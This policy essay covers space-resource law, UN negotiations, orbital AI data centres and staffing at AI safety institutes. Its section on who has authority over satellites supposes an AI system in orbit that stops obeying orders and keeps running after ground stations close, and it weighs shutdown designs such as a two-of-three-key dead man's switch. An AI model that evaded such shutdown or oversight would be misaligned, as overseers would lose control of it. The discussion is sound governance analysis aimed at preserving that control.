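The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which has 118 parties, bars states from appropriating space or any celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. This is the non-appropriation principle, set out in Article II. The treaty also requires governments to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, so a state can't easily get round the ban by sending a company.

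The treaty doesn't mention mining. On one reading, a company that digs up lunar ice can own the ice without owning the ground, just as a fishing company owns the fish it catches without owning the sea. On the other, mining turns something that belongs to nobody into private property, which is a form of appropriation. Practice so far favours the first reading. The US government treats the 382 kg of rock and soil from the Apollo missions as its own, and in 1993 Sotheby's sold a few specks of Soviet moon rock to a private buyer.

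The comparison with fishing gets less convincing as mining machinery improves. Lunar ice, unlike fish, doesn't replenish itself on any useful timescale. A company with enough robots could take apart a small asteroid and own every tonne of it without claiming the asteroid itself.

| Instrument | Who accepts it | Position on extracted material |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | 118 states | Not mentioned |
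| Moon Agreement, 1979 | 17 states | Nobody owns resources in the ground; an international regime would govern mining |
| US statute, 2015 | United States | American citizens may own and sell what they extract |
| Laws in Luxembourg (2017), the UAE (2019) and Japan (2021) | Those three countries | Broadly similar to the US statute |
| Artemis Accords, 2020 | 61 states by April 2026 | Extraction is not inherently appropriation |

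The 1979 Moon Agreement calls the Moon and its resources the "common heritage of mankind". Its parties promise that when mining is about to become feasible, they will set up a regime to govern it and share the benefits fairly. But the United States, Russia and China, the countries most likely to make mining feasible, never joined, and Saudi Arabia left after signing the Artemis Accords.

The Artemis Accords are non-binding principles for civil space exploration, led by the United States. Signatories agree to announce "safety zones" around their operations, within which others should coordinate with them to avoid interference. These zones should be temporary and no larger than necessary. But near the Moon's south pole, only a few small ridges get sunlight nearly all the time, and one modest zone could cover a whole ridge. In 2016, the astronomer Martin Elvis and two colleagues described how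 a country could control such a ridge in practice by running a simple radio antenna along it and asking everyone else not to disturb the experiment.

In *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) expect the first arrivals to take the best sites and leave latecomers to work around them. They are astronomers rather than lawyers. They call the treaty the best option so far, but point out that it has little means of enforcement and no way to settle disputes definitively.

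### The talks in Vienna

The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) has had a working group on space resources since 2021. The group is drafting non-binding recommended principles. According to the Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025), states broadly agreed that the non-appropriation principle matters for space mining. They haven't agreed on whether mining breaches it.

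The working group's drafts show how far apart its members are. *Updated Initial draft set of recommended principles*, by the group's chair and vice-chair, Freeland and Ahmed, used different colours for the original text, changes from the meetings, and proposals that the group had not yet discussed in detail. A later draft included a possible extra principle that extraction does not inherently count as national appropriation. This is the American position. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) lists the principle among the proposals that had not reached a "common understanding", with parts of the sentence still in brackets.

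In April 2026, the group agreed to work through the preamble, the definitions and the principles, in that order. Freeland promised a consolidated draft by early September and up to six more meetings, with the aim of consensus by 2027, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. At another meeting of the same session, the US delegation said that the existing legal framework works and that space needs no further binding agreements. It was willing to discuss non-binding principles, so those are probably the most the group can produce.

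MacAskill and Moorhouse were more hopeful in March 2025, when they predicted major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. One reason for optimism was a proposed conference, UNISPACE IV, the first of its kind since 1999. The UN's space office, UNOOSA, argued in its *UNISPACE IV Non Paper* for holding the conference in 2027 because work on space resources, lunar activities and sustainability would come together that year. Its *UNISPACE IV negotiating document* suggested July 12 to 23.

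COPUOS could not agree to hold the conference when it met in June 2026. *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026) describes a committee that has grown to 110 members and still takes every decision by unanimous agreement. The UN was so short of cash that it cut the session from eight days to seven, and some documents were ready only on the last afternoon. Delegates also argued over the phrase "developing countries", which the United States had rejected in February in favour of "countries in special situations". The committee failed to adopt its report, which left it without an agreed agenda for 2027. Austria offered to pay for much, but not all, of the conference.

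According to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session, 858th meeting* (2026), the chair proposed to settle the matter later by a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless a government objects before a deadline. Russia supported this plan, and China supported the UNISPACE IV conference. Even if the conference goes ahead, a binding treaty by 2027 now looks very unlikely.

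Non-binding principles could still become important. The UN General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles on outer space in 1963, and much of it became binding law in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Once the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted that treaty, they went from a public proposal to signing in less than nine months.

### Temporary limits on claims

MacAskill and Moorhouse would restrict claims to space resources before a race for them starts. Governments could ban owning or using these resources, require UN approval first, or just spread a norm against grabbing them. The limits could cover launches into orbit, resources elsewhere in the Solar System, or resources beyond it. One aim is to make a grab clearly illegal, so that other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could.

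A ban on ownership wouldn't achieve much by itself, because a company could mine a crater for decades without owning it, and its equipment would keep everyone else out. The rules would also have to limit exclusive use. Requiring UN approval could be too restrictive. If the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) gave approval under its present consensus rule, any of 110 governments could block any project for any reason. Approval by two-thirds of members might be workable, though governments with their own rockets would resent needing permission.

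The limits could also be temporary, or take effect only when an intelligence explosion begins or the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. The second trigger seems easier to measure. The Space Foundation, an American non-profit, valued the space economy at $613 billion in 2024, up 7.8% in a year. That is already 0.55% of world output, which was about $111 trillion, though this overstates the share because it compares sales with value added. But most of that money pays for things like satellite television, navigation devices and government programmes, and almost none of it comes from using resources beyond Earth's orbit.

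The table shows when the rule would take effect under each definition, counting from 2024. The $1 billion for off-world resources is an invented and generous figure.

| What counts as the space economy | Its growth | Growth of Earth's economy | Time to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, $613 billion | 7.8% a year | 5% a year | 23 years |
| Everything, $613 billion | 15% a year | 5% a year | 6.5 years |
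| Everything, $613 billion | Doubles every year | 5% a year | 11 months |
| Off-world resources only, $1 billion | 7.8% a year | 5% a year | 266 years |
| Off-world resources only, $1 billion | Doubles every year | 5% a year | 11 years |
| Off-world resources only, $1 billion | Doubles every year | Doubles every year | Never |

Under the broad definition, a boom in satellite internet could trigger limits on asteroid mining before anyone had mined an asteroid. The narrow definition fits the purpose better, but the rule might then never apply during an industrial explosion, because Earth's economy would be growing too. After seven doublings, 1% of Earth's economy would be larger than the entire world economy is today, so one company could own all the industry in space without triggering the rule.

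Statistics are also published late. The Space Foundation released its 2024 figure in July 2025, about seven months after the year ended, and an industry that doubles every year would grow by half in that time.

A fixed physical quantity would make a better trigger. Governments could agree, for example, that the limits start when equipment on the Moon and asteroids uses a total of one gigawatt of power. That is roughly 10,000 times the power available to the International Space Station, so it would leave plenty of room for science and pilot mines. The threshold wouldn't change as Earth's economy grew, and other countries could estimate how much power was being used from the size of the solar panels and the heat the machines gave off.

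### Consent for missions to other stars

MacAskill and Moorhouse think settling other star systems could become feasible soon after the first industry in space. The first probes would need to carry only information and enough machinery to start building, not people. Such probes could reach about 10 billion galaxies, each with about 100 billion stars. A settled system may be easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first to arrive could keep it indefinitely.

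The minimum energy needed to launch probes at close to the speed of light is surprisingly small. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to 99% of the speed of light takes about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, or nearly eight hours of the world's present energy use. Ten billion such probes would need about 14 seconds of the Sun's output. These figures leave out most of the engineering, including how to slow the probes down at their destination.

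MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that nobody should send missions beyond the Solar System without a high degree of international consensus. Waiting would sacrifice very little. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one in five billion reachable galaxies out of range each year, so a century of discussion would put about one in 50 million out of range.

Cheating might be less of a problem than it seems. A government could probably launch a one-kilogram probe at 1% of the speed of light in secret, because this takes only as much energy as a large power station produces in a little over an hour. But the probe would take more than 400 years to reach the nearest star, and one travelling at 99% of the speed of light could leave four centuries later and still get there first. Inspectors would therefore mainly need to watch for fast launches, which require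 an enormous amount of power in a short time.

The rule would have to exempt ordinary scientific missions, such as the five NASA spacecraft already on their way out of the Solar System, which cannot build anything. It would also have to define consensus. Requiring unanimity would let one government block settlement forever, while requiring only a simple majority would let that majority divide the galaxy among its own members.

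MacAskill and Moorhouse think a clause on this might seem unobjectionable in a new treaty because so few people in space law are paying attention to it. After the argument over "developing countries", it's hard to be sure that no one in Vienna would object. But no government has an interstellar settlement programme to protect, so the clause would be easier to agree on now than later.

### The deep seabed as a precedent

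At the April session, Greece suggested to the United Nations that the working group could learn from how an international authority administers the seabed. The comparison is useful because governments have already tried to share out seabed minerals that lie outside every country's territory. The most sought-after are polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese that lie several kilometres down on the Pacific floor.

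The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares the seabed beyond national jurisdiction to be the common heritage of mankind, a phrase the Moon Agreement also uses. To mine there, a company needs a government to sponsor it and a contract from the International Seabed Authority. To reduce the advantage of arriving first, the convention required each applicant to identify two areas of equal estimated value, one of which the authority would keep for developing countries or for its own mining enterprise.

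Industrial countries objected to other parts of the scheme, including limits on production and a duty to transfer technology. A 1994 agreement dropped the parts they disliked most, and most of these countries then joined the convention. The United States signed the agreement, but the Senate never approved the convention.

The authority has since issued about thirty contracts for exploration but none for commercial mining, because its members can't agree on the rules. In 2021, Nauru, which sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, invoked a clause that gave the authority two years to finish the rules. The authority missed the July 2023 deadline and still had no rules when its 2025 session ended. By then, about 40 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause on mining, mainly because scientists know so little about life on the deep seabed.

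On April 24, 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 American law that lets the government license its own citizens to mine the international seabed. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied five days later. The secretary-general of the International Seabed Authority objected that no country could authorise this alone, and China objected too. In January 2026, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration changed its rules to let companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. The Metals Company then filed a new application covering a larger area. Nobody had yet mined the international seabed commercially under either the American or the international system.

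If a regulator can never approve mining, companies have a reason to look for another one. After three decades, the International Seabed Authority still had not finished its rules for commercial mining, and The Metals Company applied instead to the United States, which has never joined the authority. A UN body that required a unanimous vote to approve space mining could easily lose applicants in the same way.

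The convention may still have some force against American permits. Its roughly 170 parties must not recognise rights to seabed minerals acquired outside its system. A mining company needs shipping firms, smelters and customers, many of them in those countries, and some may decide that the metal isn't worth the legal trouble. That pressure depends on the nodules coming ashore. If a company's robots turned asteroid iron into more robots in space, nobody could refuse the iron at a port.

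The seabed rule about offering two areas could transfer to space more easily. A company that wanted to mine ice near the lunar south pole could survey two deposits of similar value and get exclusive use of one, while the other stayed open for latecomers. This would slow the company much less than a ban would, although it might struggle to find two equally good deposits.

### Investment, enforcement and timing

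Mining companies would say that limits on claims scare off investors, and delay alone can greatly reduce a project's value. If a mine will be worth $10 billion in ten years and investors want a return of 15% a year, the project is worth about $2.5 billion today. If approval takes an extra five years, it is worth $1.2 billion. Uncertainty could deter investors more than delay, since nobody wants to build a mine that might be confiscated under a later treaty. In June 2025, two months after Trump's order, Korea Zinc agreed to invest about $85 million in The Metals Company, so a permit from a single powerful government may be enough to attract money.

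Cost, not law, currently holds back asteroid mining. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission cost more than $1 billion and brought back about 120 grams of asteroid material. Limits that applied only above a high threshold would barely affect anything companies can now plan, especially if mines already operating were guaranteed the right to continue at their existing size.

The United States has also shown with the seabed that a powerful country may simply go ahead. The Outer Space Treaty lets any party leave with a year's notice, a short delay for a country about to gain enormous resources. Rules would be easiest to enforce early on, while operations in space still depended on foreign suppliers, ground stations and insurance. Once an industry in space could supply itself, other governments would have little left to withhold. The limits therefore need to start well before that point, which is another reason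 to prefer a gigawatt to 1% of a growing economy.

The February 2026 memo on which questions can wait would leave most of this until later, and physical estimates partly support that. Solar power on Earth could expand so much that an economy doubling every year might go more than a decade before needing energy from space. By then, AI could probably draft a better system for dividing up the asteroids than anyone could now.

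The working group hopes to finish its principles in 2027 and may decide in them whether extraction counts as appropriation. If it decides that extraction doesn't, and sets no condition about scale, companies and governments will cite that decision for decades. The delegates could avoid this without designing a system for the asteroids, by adding that the principle covers extraction at roughly today's scale and that states will review it before anyone mines enough to exclude others.

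## Data centres in orbit

AI companies already plan to use the space just above Earth. On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave SpaceX permission to deploy up to a million satellites to serve as orbital data centres.

### What companies have filed and flown

SpaceX applied for the licence on January 30. In its public notice, the FCC (2026) quoted the company's description of the system as a first step towards a civilisation that can harness the Sun's full power. A million satellites would be roughly 50 times the number now in orbit, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). Blue Origin filed a plan called Project Sunrise in March, according to EvoDefence's *The Race to Orbit* (2026). Via Satellite's *Are Orbital Data Centers the Next Frontier of AI Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that the startup Starcloud wants 88,000 satellites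 and that Google is exploring clusters of its own AI chips in space.

Much less computing hardware has reached orbit. Starcloud launched a 60 kg test satellite in 2025 carrying one Nvidia H100, a chip that large data centres on the ground use by the hundred thousand. A Chinese project, the Three-Body Computing Constellation, has 12 working satellites and has run one of Alibaba's language models in orbit.

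### What the November licence requires

SpaceX calls its planned constellation Starmind. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) lists the deadlines SpaceX must meet to keep its licence.

| Deadline | Satellites that must be working |
|---|---|
| November 2033 | 1 |
| November 2035 | 100,000 |
| November 2038 | 500,000 |
| November 2040 | 1,000,000 |

Going from 500,000 satellites to a million in two years would take an average of about 685 new ones a day, not counting replacements for any that fail. But SpaceX has seven years to get a single satellite working, so the licence is weak evidence that a large constellation is coming.

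The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for satellites below 600 km. Four of the six planned altitude bands are higher, and SpaceX must file a final plan before using them. SpaceX wants to leave some dead satellites in disposal orbits or send them into orbit around the Sun, instead of letting them burn up in the atmosphere. The FCC put off deciding whether to allow this. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* lists the American Astronomical Society and the satellite operators Amazon Leo and Viasat among the objectors. The astronomers worry about bright satellites and about heat that could interfere with infrared telescopes.

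SpaceX must report twice a year on how many satellites are in orbit, how many have re-entered, and how often operators acted to avoid a close approach. Officials can't tell from these figures how many chips are running or what they are doing, which is understandable because the FCC's job is to prevent radio interference and debris. But Mack (2026), in *‘Data centers in space’*, quotes the hope that Starmind will "extend America's lead in superintelligence", and a project with that aim raises questions that a radio licence doesn't cover.

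### The cost of power in orbit

The main attraction is sunlight. A satellite can follow the line between day and night around the Earth and stay in the sun almost all the time. Its solar panels produce three to five times as much energy as the same panels at a good site on the ground, and it needs few batteries. A company also avoids local opposition to construction and a wait of up to five years for a grid connection.

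Forethought estimates that solar panels able to supply one kilowatt continuously for five years in orbit would cost $1,198 and weigh 17.56 kg. Off-grid solar power on Earth, with batteries and a gas turbine for backup, costs $5,590 per kilowatt. Whether power is cheaper in orbit therefore depends on the launch cost per kilogram.

| Launch cost per kg | Cost of launching the panels | Total for 1 kW in orbit | Total for 1 kW on Earth |
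|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 (roughly today) | $26,340 | $27,538 | $5,590 |
| $250 | $4,390 | $5,588 | $5,590 |
| $100 | $1,756 | $2,954 | $5,590 |
| $50 | $878 | $2,076 | $5,590 |

The break-even point of $250 makes space look better than it should, because it spreads the whole cost of the equipment on Earth over only five years. If that equipment lasted 20 years and investors wanted a 10% annual return, launch would have to cost about $75 per kilogram for orbital power to break even.

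Power is also a small part of the total cost. Forethought's full model spreads the cost of buildings and power equipment on Earth over 20 years. In that model, the cheapest data centre on the ground costs $36,800 per kilowatt over five years, and chips account for $25,600 of that. An orbital data centre would cost $48,200 per kilowatt at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, and $35,000 at $100 per kilogram if its servers were also 17% lighter than those on Earth. So orbit becomes competitive at a launch price of roughly $100 per kilogram, where it would save only about 5%.

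In *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026), of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reaches a similar condition from an estimate that a satellite needs about 40 kg of hardware per kilowatt of computing. Infrastructure on Earth costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, so to match it, a satellite can cost at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch. The lower figure looks more realistic, because everything except chips costs only about $11,200 per kilowatt in Forethought's cheapest case on Earth. If launch cost $100 per kilogram, SpaceX would have to build its satellites for about $150 to $180 per kilogram.

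Only SpaceX's Starship rocket seems likely to make launches that cheap soon. Forethought estimates a cost of about $93 per kilogram if both stages each fly ten times, and $228 if SpaceX reuses only the booster. By early 2026, SpaceX had reflown a booster but had not caught or reflown the upper stage. SpaceX was still running test flights in November (photograph in Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*).

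### Cooling, repairs and slow connections

In the vacuum of space, there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it from large panels. Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, cites a calculation that one orbital data centre would need 2.15 million square feet (about 200,000 square metres) of radiators. This is less prohibitive than it sounds. Forethought calculates that a panel at 20°C can radiate 633 watts per square metre, so this area could remove more than 120 megawatts of heat. Spread over a thousand satellites, it would be 200 square metres each.

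The radiators' weight matters more than their area. The International Space Station's radiators shed about 13 watts of heat per kilogram, while Forethought assumes 175 or more from carbon-fibre panels that nobody has flown at this scale. If radiators didn't improve, cooling would add about $3.5 billion per gigawatt at $100 per kilogram, which is more than the saving.

Failed chips are a more certain cost. Forethought estimates that about 9% of chips fail each year, based on Meta's experience with a cluster of 16,384 chips on the ground. Technicians can replace failed chips on Earth, but a satellite that lost 9% of its chips each year without replacement would have 62% left after five years. Its panels and radiators would then have more capacity than the remaining chips needed. Forethought includes this loss in its totals, but nobody knows the true failure rate in orbit.

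Connections between satellites are slow too. Today's commercial laser links carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second, far too little for training a leading model across thousands of chips. Google hopes to reach one or two terabits per second by flying satellites close together. Until links that fast work, orbital data centres will be better suited to running models than to training them.

### Who has authority over a satellite

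The title of JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) overstates the legal problem. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and every country that launched it or helped launch it is liable for damage it causes. An American court could order SpaceX to switch off a satellite registered in the United States, just as it could order a company to switch off a data centre in Texas.

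Companies might shop around for a country to register their satellites in. If a Luxembourg company launched from Texas, the two governments could agree that Luxembourg would register the satellite. The United States would lose jurisdiction but could still have to pay if the satellite hurt someone. That liability gives it a reason to set conditions before launch, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already reviews payloads for risks to public safety and national security.

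Enforcement is harder in orbit. Police with a warrant can enter a building, copy its records, remove the chips or cut the power. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that if a company or an AI system stopped obeying orders, officials would have two bad options for chips in orbit: shoot down the satellites or hope that the company still cared about court orders. Closing ground stations would hurt the company's business, but the company could move to a backup site, and AI agents on the satellites could keep working in the meantime.

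Refusing permission for new launches would be too slow a way to shut down an orbital data centre. If 9% of its chips failed each year, a constellation would still have 83% of them after two years. Shooting it down would be very expensive. A gigawatt of computing needs 10,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each. At $10 million per missile, destroying them all would cost $100 billion, nearly three times what it would cost to build and launch them at a launch price of $100 per kilogram.

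Leicht nevertheless defends building anti-satellite weapons, arguing that countries need some way to deter a rival from starting a reckless intelligence explosion in orbit. Debris from destroyed satellites would do the most harm to whichever country had the most satellites, so a country could make a credible threat without a missile for every target. But the weapons would be a terrible substitute for an off-switch, because the debris would also threaten everyone else's satellites, perhaps for decades. Leicht accepts that such weapons could ruin orbital computing altogether.

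### Limits on training when the chips are in space

An agreement to limit AI training depends on finding data centres and checking what they do. Finding them is easier in orbit, because anyone with good telescopes can count large satellites and estimate the area of their solar panels. The array planned for SpaceX's next Starlink satellites produces about 196 watts per square metre, so 10,000 satellites, each with 500 square metres of similar panels, could supply about a gigawatt. A constellation of that size would be much harder to hide than a building.

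Checking how the satellites use that power is harder, because inspectors can't visit. Slow connections between satellites would make giant training runs less likely, but would do much less to limit automated AI research. Thousands of AI agents can write code and plan experiments on separate satellites without exchanging much data, and some small experiments would fit on a single satellite. A treaty that limited only large training runs could therefore allow much of an intelligence explosion's research labour to continue in orbit.

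Inspectors would have one advantage, because every satellite has to pass through one of a small number of launch sites. They could check the chips there and install a sealed device to record how the satellite uses them. After launch, the owner couldn't open the satellite to tamper with the device. The owner could still attack it through software, though, and SpaceX would presumably object to Chinese inspectors examining its hardware, as Chinese companies would to American inspectors.

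The Space Review notes that Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March to halt construction of new AI data centres until the country has strong safeguards. If such a law covered only buildings, it would give companies another reason to put data centres in orbit.

### Rockets and AI models under one owner

SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI as well as the rocket that every large orbital data centre may need. Forethought thinks rivals are three to five years behind on key milestones. SpaceX could therefore sell launches to AI companies that compete with its own. According to Tokos, Anthropic already has a partnership with SpaceX that includes interest in orbital data centres, and Google, an early SpaceX investor, is in talks about developing them.

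Suppose a launch costs SpaceX $50 per kilogram and it charges other AI companies $200. If the satellites weigh 40 kg per kilowatt, a rival would pay $6 billion more than SpaceX to launch each gigawatt. SpaceX could also launch its own satellites first, which might matter more than price if AI capabilities were doubling every few months.

Political power would also become more concentrated. States and counties can now influence AI companies by granting or refusing permits for data centres. Leicht expects that influence to pass to the FCC, the FAA and a few launch sites, including Starbase, the Texas company town whose mayor is a SpaceX executive. Other democracies could build their own launch sites (Leicht suggests Norway, Canada and Australia, among others), but a launch site is of limited use to a country without a cheap rocket.

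### Conditions, registers and fair access

The FCC approved SpaceX's lower altitudes but held back the higher ones until the company files a better plan for debris. A regulator could set a similar licence condition for orbital computing by approving the first 100 megawatts and holding back the rest until the company shows that officials can shut the computers down remotely. The FCC might need new authority from Congress to do this. Its July licensing reforms mostly cut rules and created a presumption that some applications are acceptable, although they also require operators to share tracking data (Breaking Defense, 2026).

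Leicht wants remote oversight and a shutdown system in place before large constellations launch, possibly as a dead man's switch. One version could work like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a circuit into each satellite that lets the AI chips run only while they have a valid permit.
2. Three separate authorities hold keys, and any two of them can sign a new permit each day.
3. If no permit arrives for three days, the AI chips lose power. The steering and radio keep working, so the satellite can still avoid collisions.

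Under this arrangement, no single authority could shut down the constellation or keep it running. But an enemy could shut it down by jamming the signals for three days. Iran's jamming of Starlink in 2026 blocked over 80% of the data at first, and SpaceX never fully restored the service. A longer grace period would reduce that danger but would also give a runaway AI more time.

A register would be simpler. States already tell the United Nations a satellite's orbit and general function, and they could add its computing power, its operator and who can shut it down. The Lowy Institute wants operators to publish satellite counts, orbits and their dependence on ground stations, but its list omits computing power. Telescopes could reveal whether a satellite's computing power had been grossly understated. *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* (2026) suggests recording what the chips did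 in tamper-evident logs, which auditors could read from the ground.

In 1906, Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because railways that owned coal mines could squeeze out other mines. An equivalent ban to protect competition in orbit would stop SpaceX from launching its own satellites, which would be too drastic when no other company can launch so cheaply. Congress could do less damage by requiring SpaceX to offer rivals the same prices and places in the launch queue as it gives itself, though regulators would have to work out what SpaceX charges itself.

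American rules wouldn't cover China's satellites. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026) reports that China is building control stations and partnerships across Africa and South America to support its growing presence in orbit. A shared register is probably the easiest first step, because each country could check much of the other's entry without an inspection.

### Reasons to doubt the forecasts

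Most of the optimistic forecasts come from people with a financial interest in orbital data centres. In February, Fortune (2026) reported Elon Musk's prediction that orbit would be the most economical place for AI within 30 to 36 months. SpaceX sold shares to the public four months later, and Tokos points out that orbital data centres featured prominently in the offering although there was no clear proof that they work. Lawmakers who believed the forecasts might relax rules on debris or launches for an industry that never develops.

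Forethought doesn't expect orbital computing to matter much before 2030, but even in its slow scenario, Starship flies three times a day in 2031. SpaceX's smaller Falcon 9 flew 165 times in 2025. A reader of Forethought's newsletter gives less than a 5% chance that launch costs will fall to $100 per kilogram, or that Starship will fly daily, by 2032. The FAA's current approvals allow only 145 Starship launches a year, enough to put about half a gigawatt of data centres in orbit, whereas forecasters expect perhaps 100 gigawatts of new data centres on Earth by 2030.

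These are good reasons not to create a space AI agency now, but weaker reasons to postpone designing an off-switch, because nobody can add a circuit to a satellite already in orbit. A threshold of 100 megawatts would exempt test satellites, but at Leicht's estimate of 250 launches per gigawatt, a company could reach it in 25 launches. At one launch a day, that would take less than a month, so engineers would need to have tested the switch before regular launches began.

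## How many people work on each question

People who worry about an intelligence explosion often claim that almost nobody is designing the off-switches, robot registers and honesty tests it would require. Whether they are right depends mainly on whom they count as working on these things.

A narrow count covers people whose job is to work out how to answer one of these questions if AI progress becomes very fast. A broad count covers everyone who works on the subject, whatever pace of AI progress they expect. A lawyer who gets radio licences for satellite companies belongs in the broad count for space but not the narrow one. Governments' AI institutes don't fit neatly into either count because they mostly test today's models. However, they employ many of the people who would notice an intelligence explosion starting.

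### The American and British institutes

In 2026, the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but Congress did not increase its funding. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. The Institute for Progress puts its total funding for the year at about $15 million, because it could also draw on a $10 million loan spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, a period that ended in September. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gave its budget as $10 million a year.

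A rough estimate is that CAISI, the American centre, has at most about 33 staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that Britain's AI Security Institute had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the British institute had roughly 100 in May.

The other method uses the Institute for Progress's model of what the centre should cost. The model assumes a salary of $195,200 and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other internal costs. It then adds 10% for overheads, and to that total adds another 10% for contractors and 8% for computing. That comes to about $456,000 per person, so 184 people cost $84 million, the budget the think tank recommends. The table applies the same rate to other budgets.

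| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Staff it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress, fiscal 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | The same, plus half the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | A House bill to make the centre permanent | 44 |
| $27 million | The president's request for fiscal 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | Institute for Progress | 184 |
| $100 million | The House bill's sponsor, on what the centre really needs | 219 |

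Hardly anyone defends the present budget. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in July that the centre could use more resources. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, has recommended $50–100 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up an enlarged centre with its own high-security computing. The House bill proposes only $20 million because, according to Transformer, a procedural rule keeps bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it.

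More money wouldn't solve the centre's other problems. In April, the White House removed a new director after four days. The replacement resigned within months, and the head of the centre's parent agency is now filling in. In June, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. At the end of September, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams, none of which was hiring. It also listed seventeen tasks from the administration's AI plan, about one for every two employees.

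The centre also has little influence. It appears to have tested Anthropic's models days before the government blocked them, but Transformer found that the test results had little effect on the decision. IFP therefore considers the centre's autonomy more important than its size. IFP also calls $84 million a minimum, since managing a response to automated AI research would probably take much more.

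Britain's institute is much better funded. ABC News puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year. Transformer's ratio of almost six to one, which includes the loan, implies a little under $90 million. The £360 million in government backing reported by The Star must therefore cover five or six years. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised another £120 million in October, as part of the package announced in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is about two years' spending at the current rate. The United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government's budget.

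Not all of the British institute's staff count as working on automated AI research, since their main subjects are hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. The institute can't compel companies to do anything, and companies don't tell it how they train their best models, which is much of what an outsider would need to know to spot an intelligence explosion. It pays most of its staff no more than £145,000 a year, while AI companies have offered some of them millions. The government is also breaking up the institute's parent department. A member of the House of Lords, quoted in Computer Weekly, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or about three generations of leading AI models.

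### Research groups outside government

Forethought probably comes closer than any other organisation to working on this whole set of questions, and it has a very small staff. Its *2025 Fundraiser* set out two plans for 2026, one for the equivalent of 12.93 full-time staff on a budget of $4.1 million and the other for 16.02 on $5.1 million. It asked donors for $3.9 million to fund the larger plan until June 2027. Forethought was not short of money, having raised $5.2 million over the previous 12 months, according to its page on a donation site.

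Those staff also cover other subjects. The plan names five research topics: AI character, AI-enabled coups, how to reach a very good future, deals with AI systems, and space. That averages about three people per topic, including managers and support staff. Only space directly matches one of the areas here, though work on AI character and deals overlaps with honest chatbots and AI rights.

Forethought has run a six-month fellowship on space governance with three full-time scholars and the equivalent of one or two more people in support and research, or 2 to 2.5 person-years of work. It puts the space industry's lobbying at tens of millions of dollars a year. If a lobbyist costs $400,000 a year, even $20 million would pay for 50 of them. Forethought sees this low spending as an opportunity, because a think tank with a modest budget could be noticeable. But it is less confident about space than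 about its other proposals, since space might matter only late in an intelligence explosion.

Even fewer people seem to work on automated industry. According to the summary of a Forethought podcast, the industrial explosion gets about 1% of the attention that the intelligence explosion gets. This is a loose comparison and doesn't directly measure staff, but if 300 people worked on the intelligence explosion, 1% would be three people. A similarly small group of five wrote the main studies of how fast robots and factories could multiply: Davidson and Hadshar, Denain and Rivière, and Binder. According to Forethought, Binder, who wrote the most detailed study, is a senior researcher on the biosecurity team at Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker. All five mostly studied the speed of growth, and the number of people working full-time on how to govern automated industry could easily be zero.

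The study of digital minds is a small but recognisable field. Anthropic hired its first full-time AI welfare researcher in 2024, and Robert Long helped found Eleos AI Research, a non-profit on the same subject. In early 2024, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours knew of perhaps a few dozen people working on what it considered the most important questions about digital minds. The number has probably grown since.

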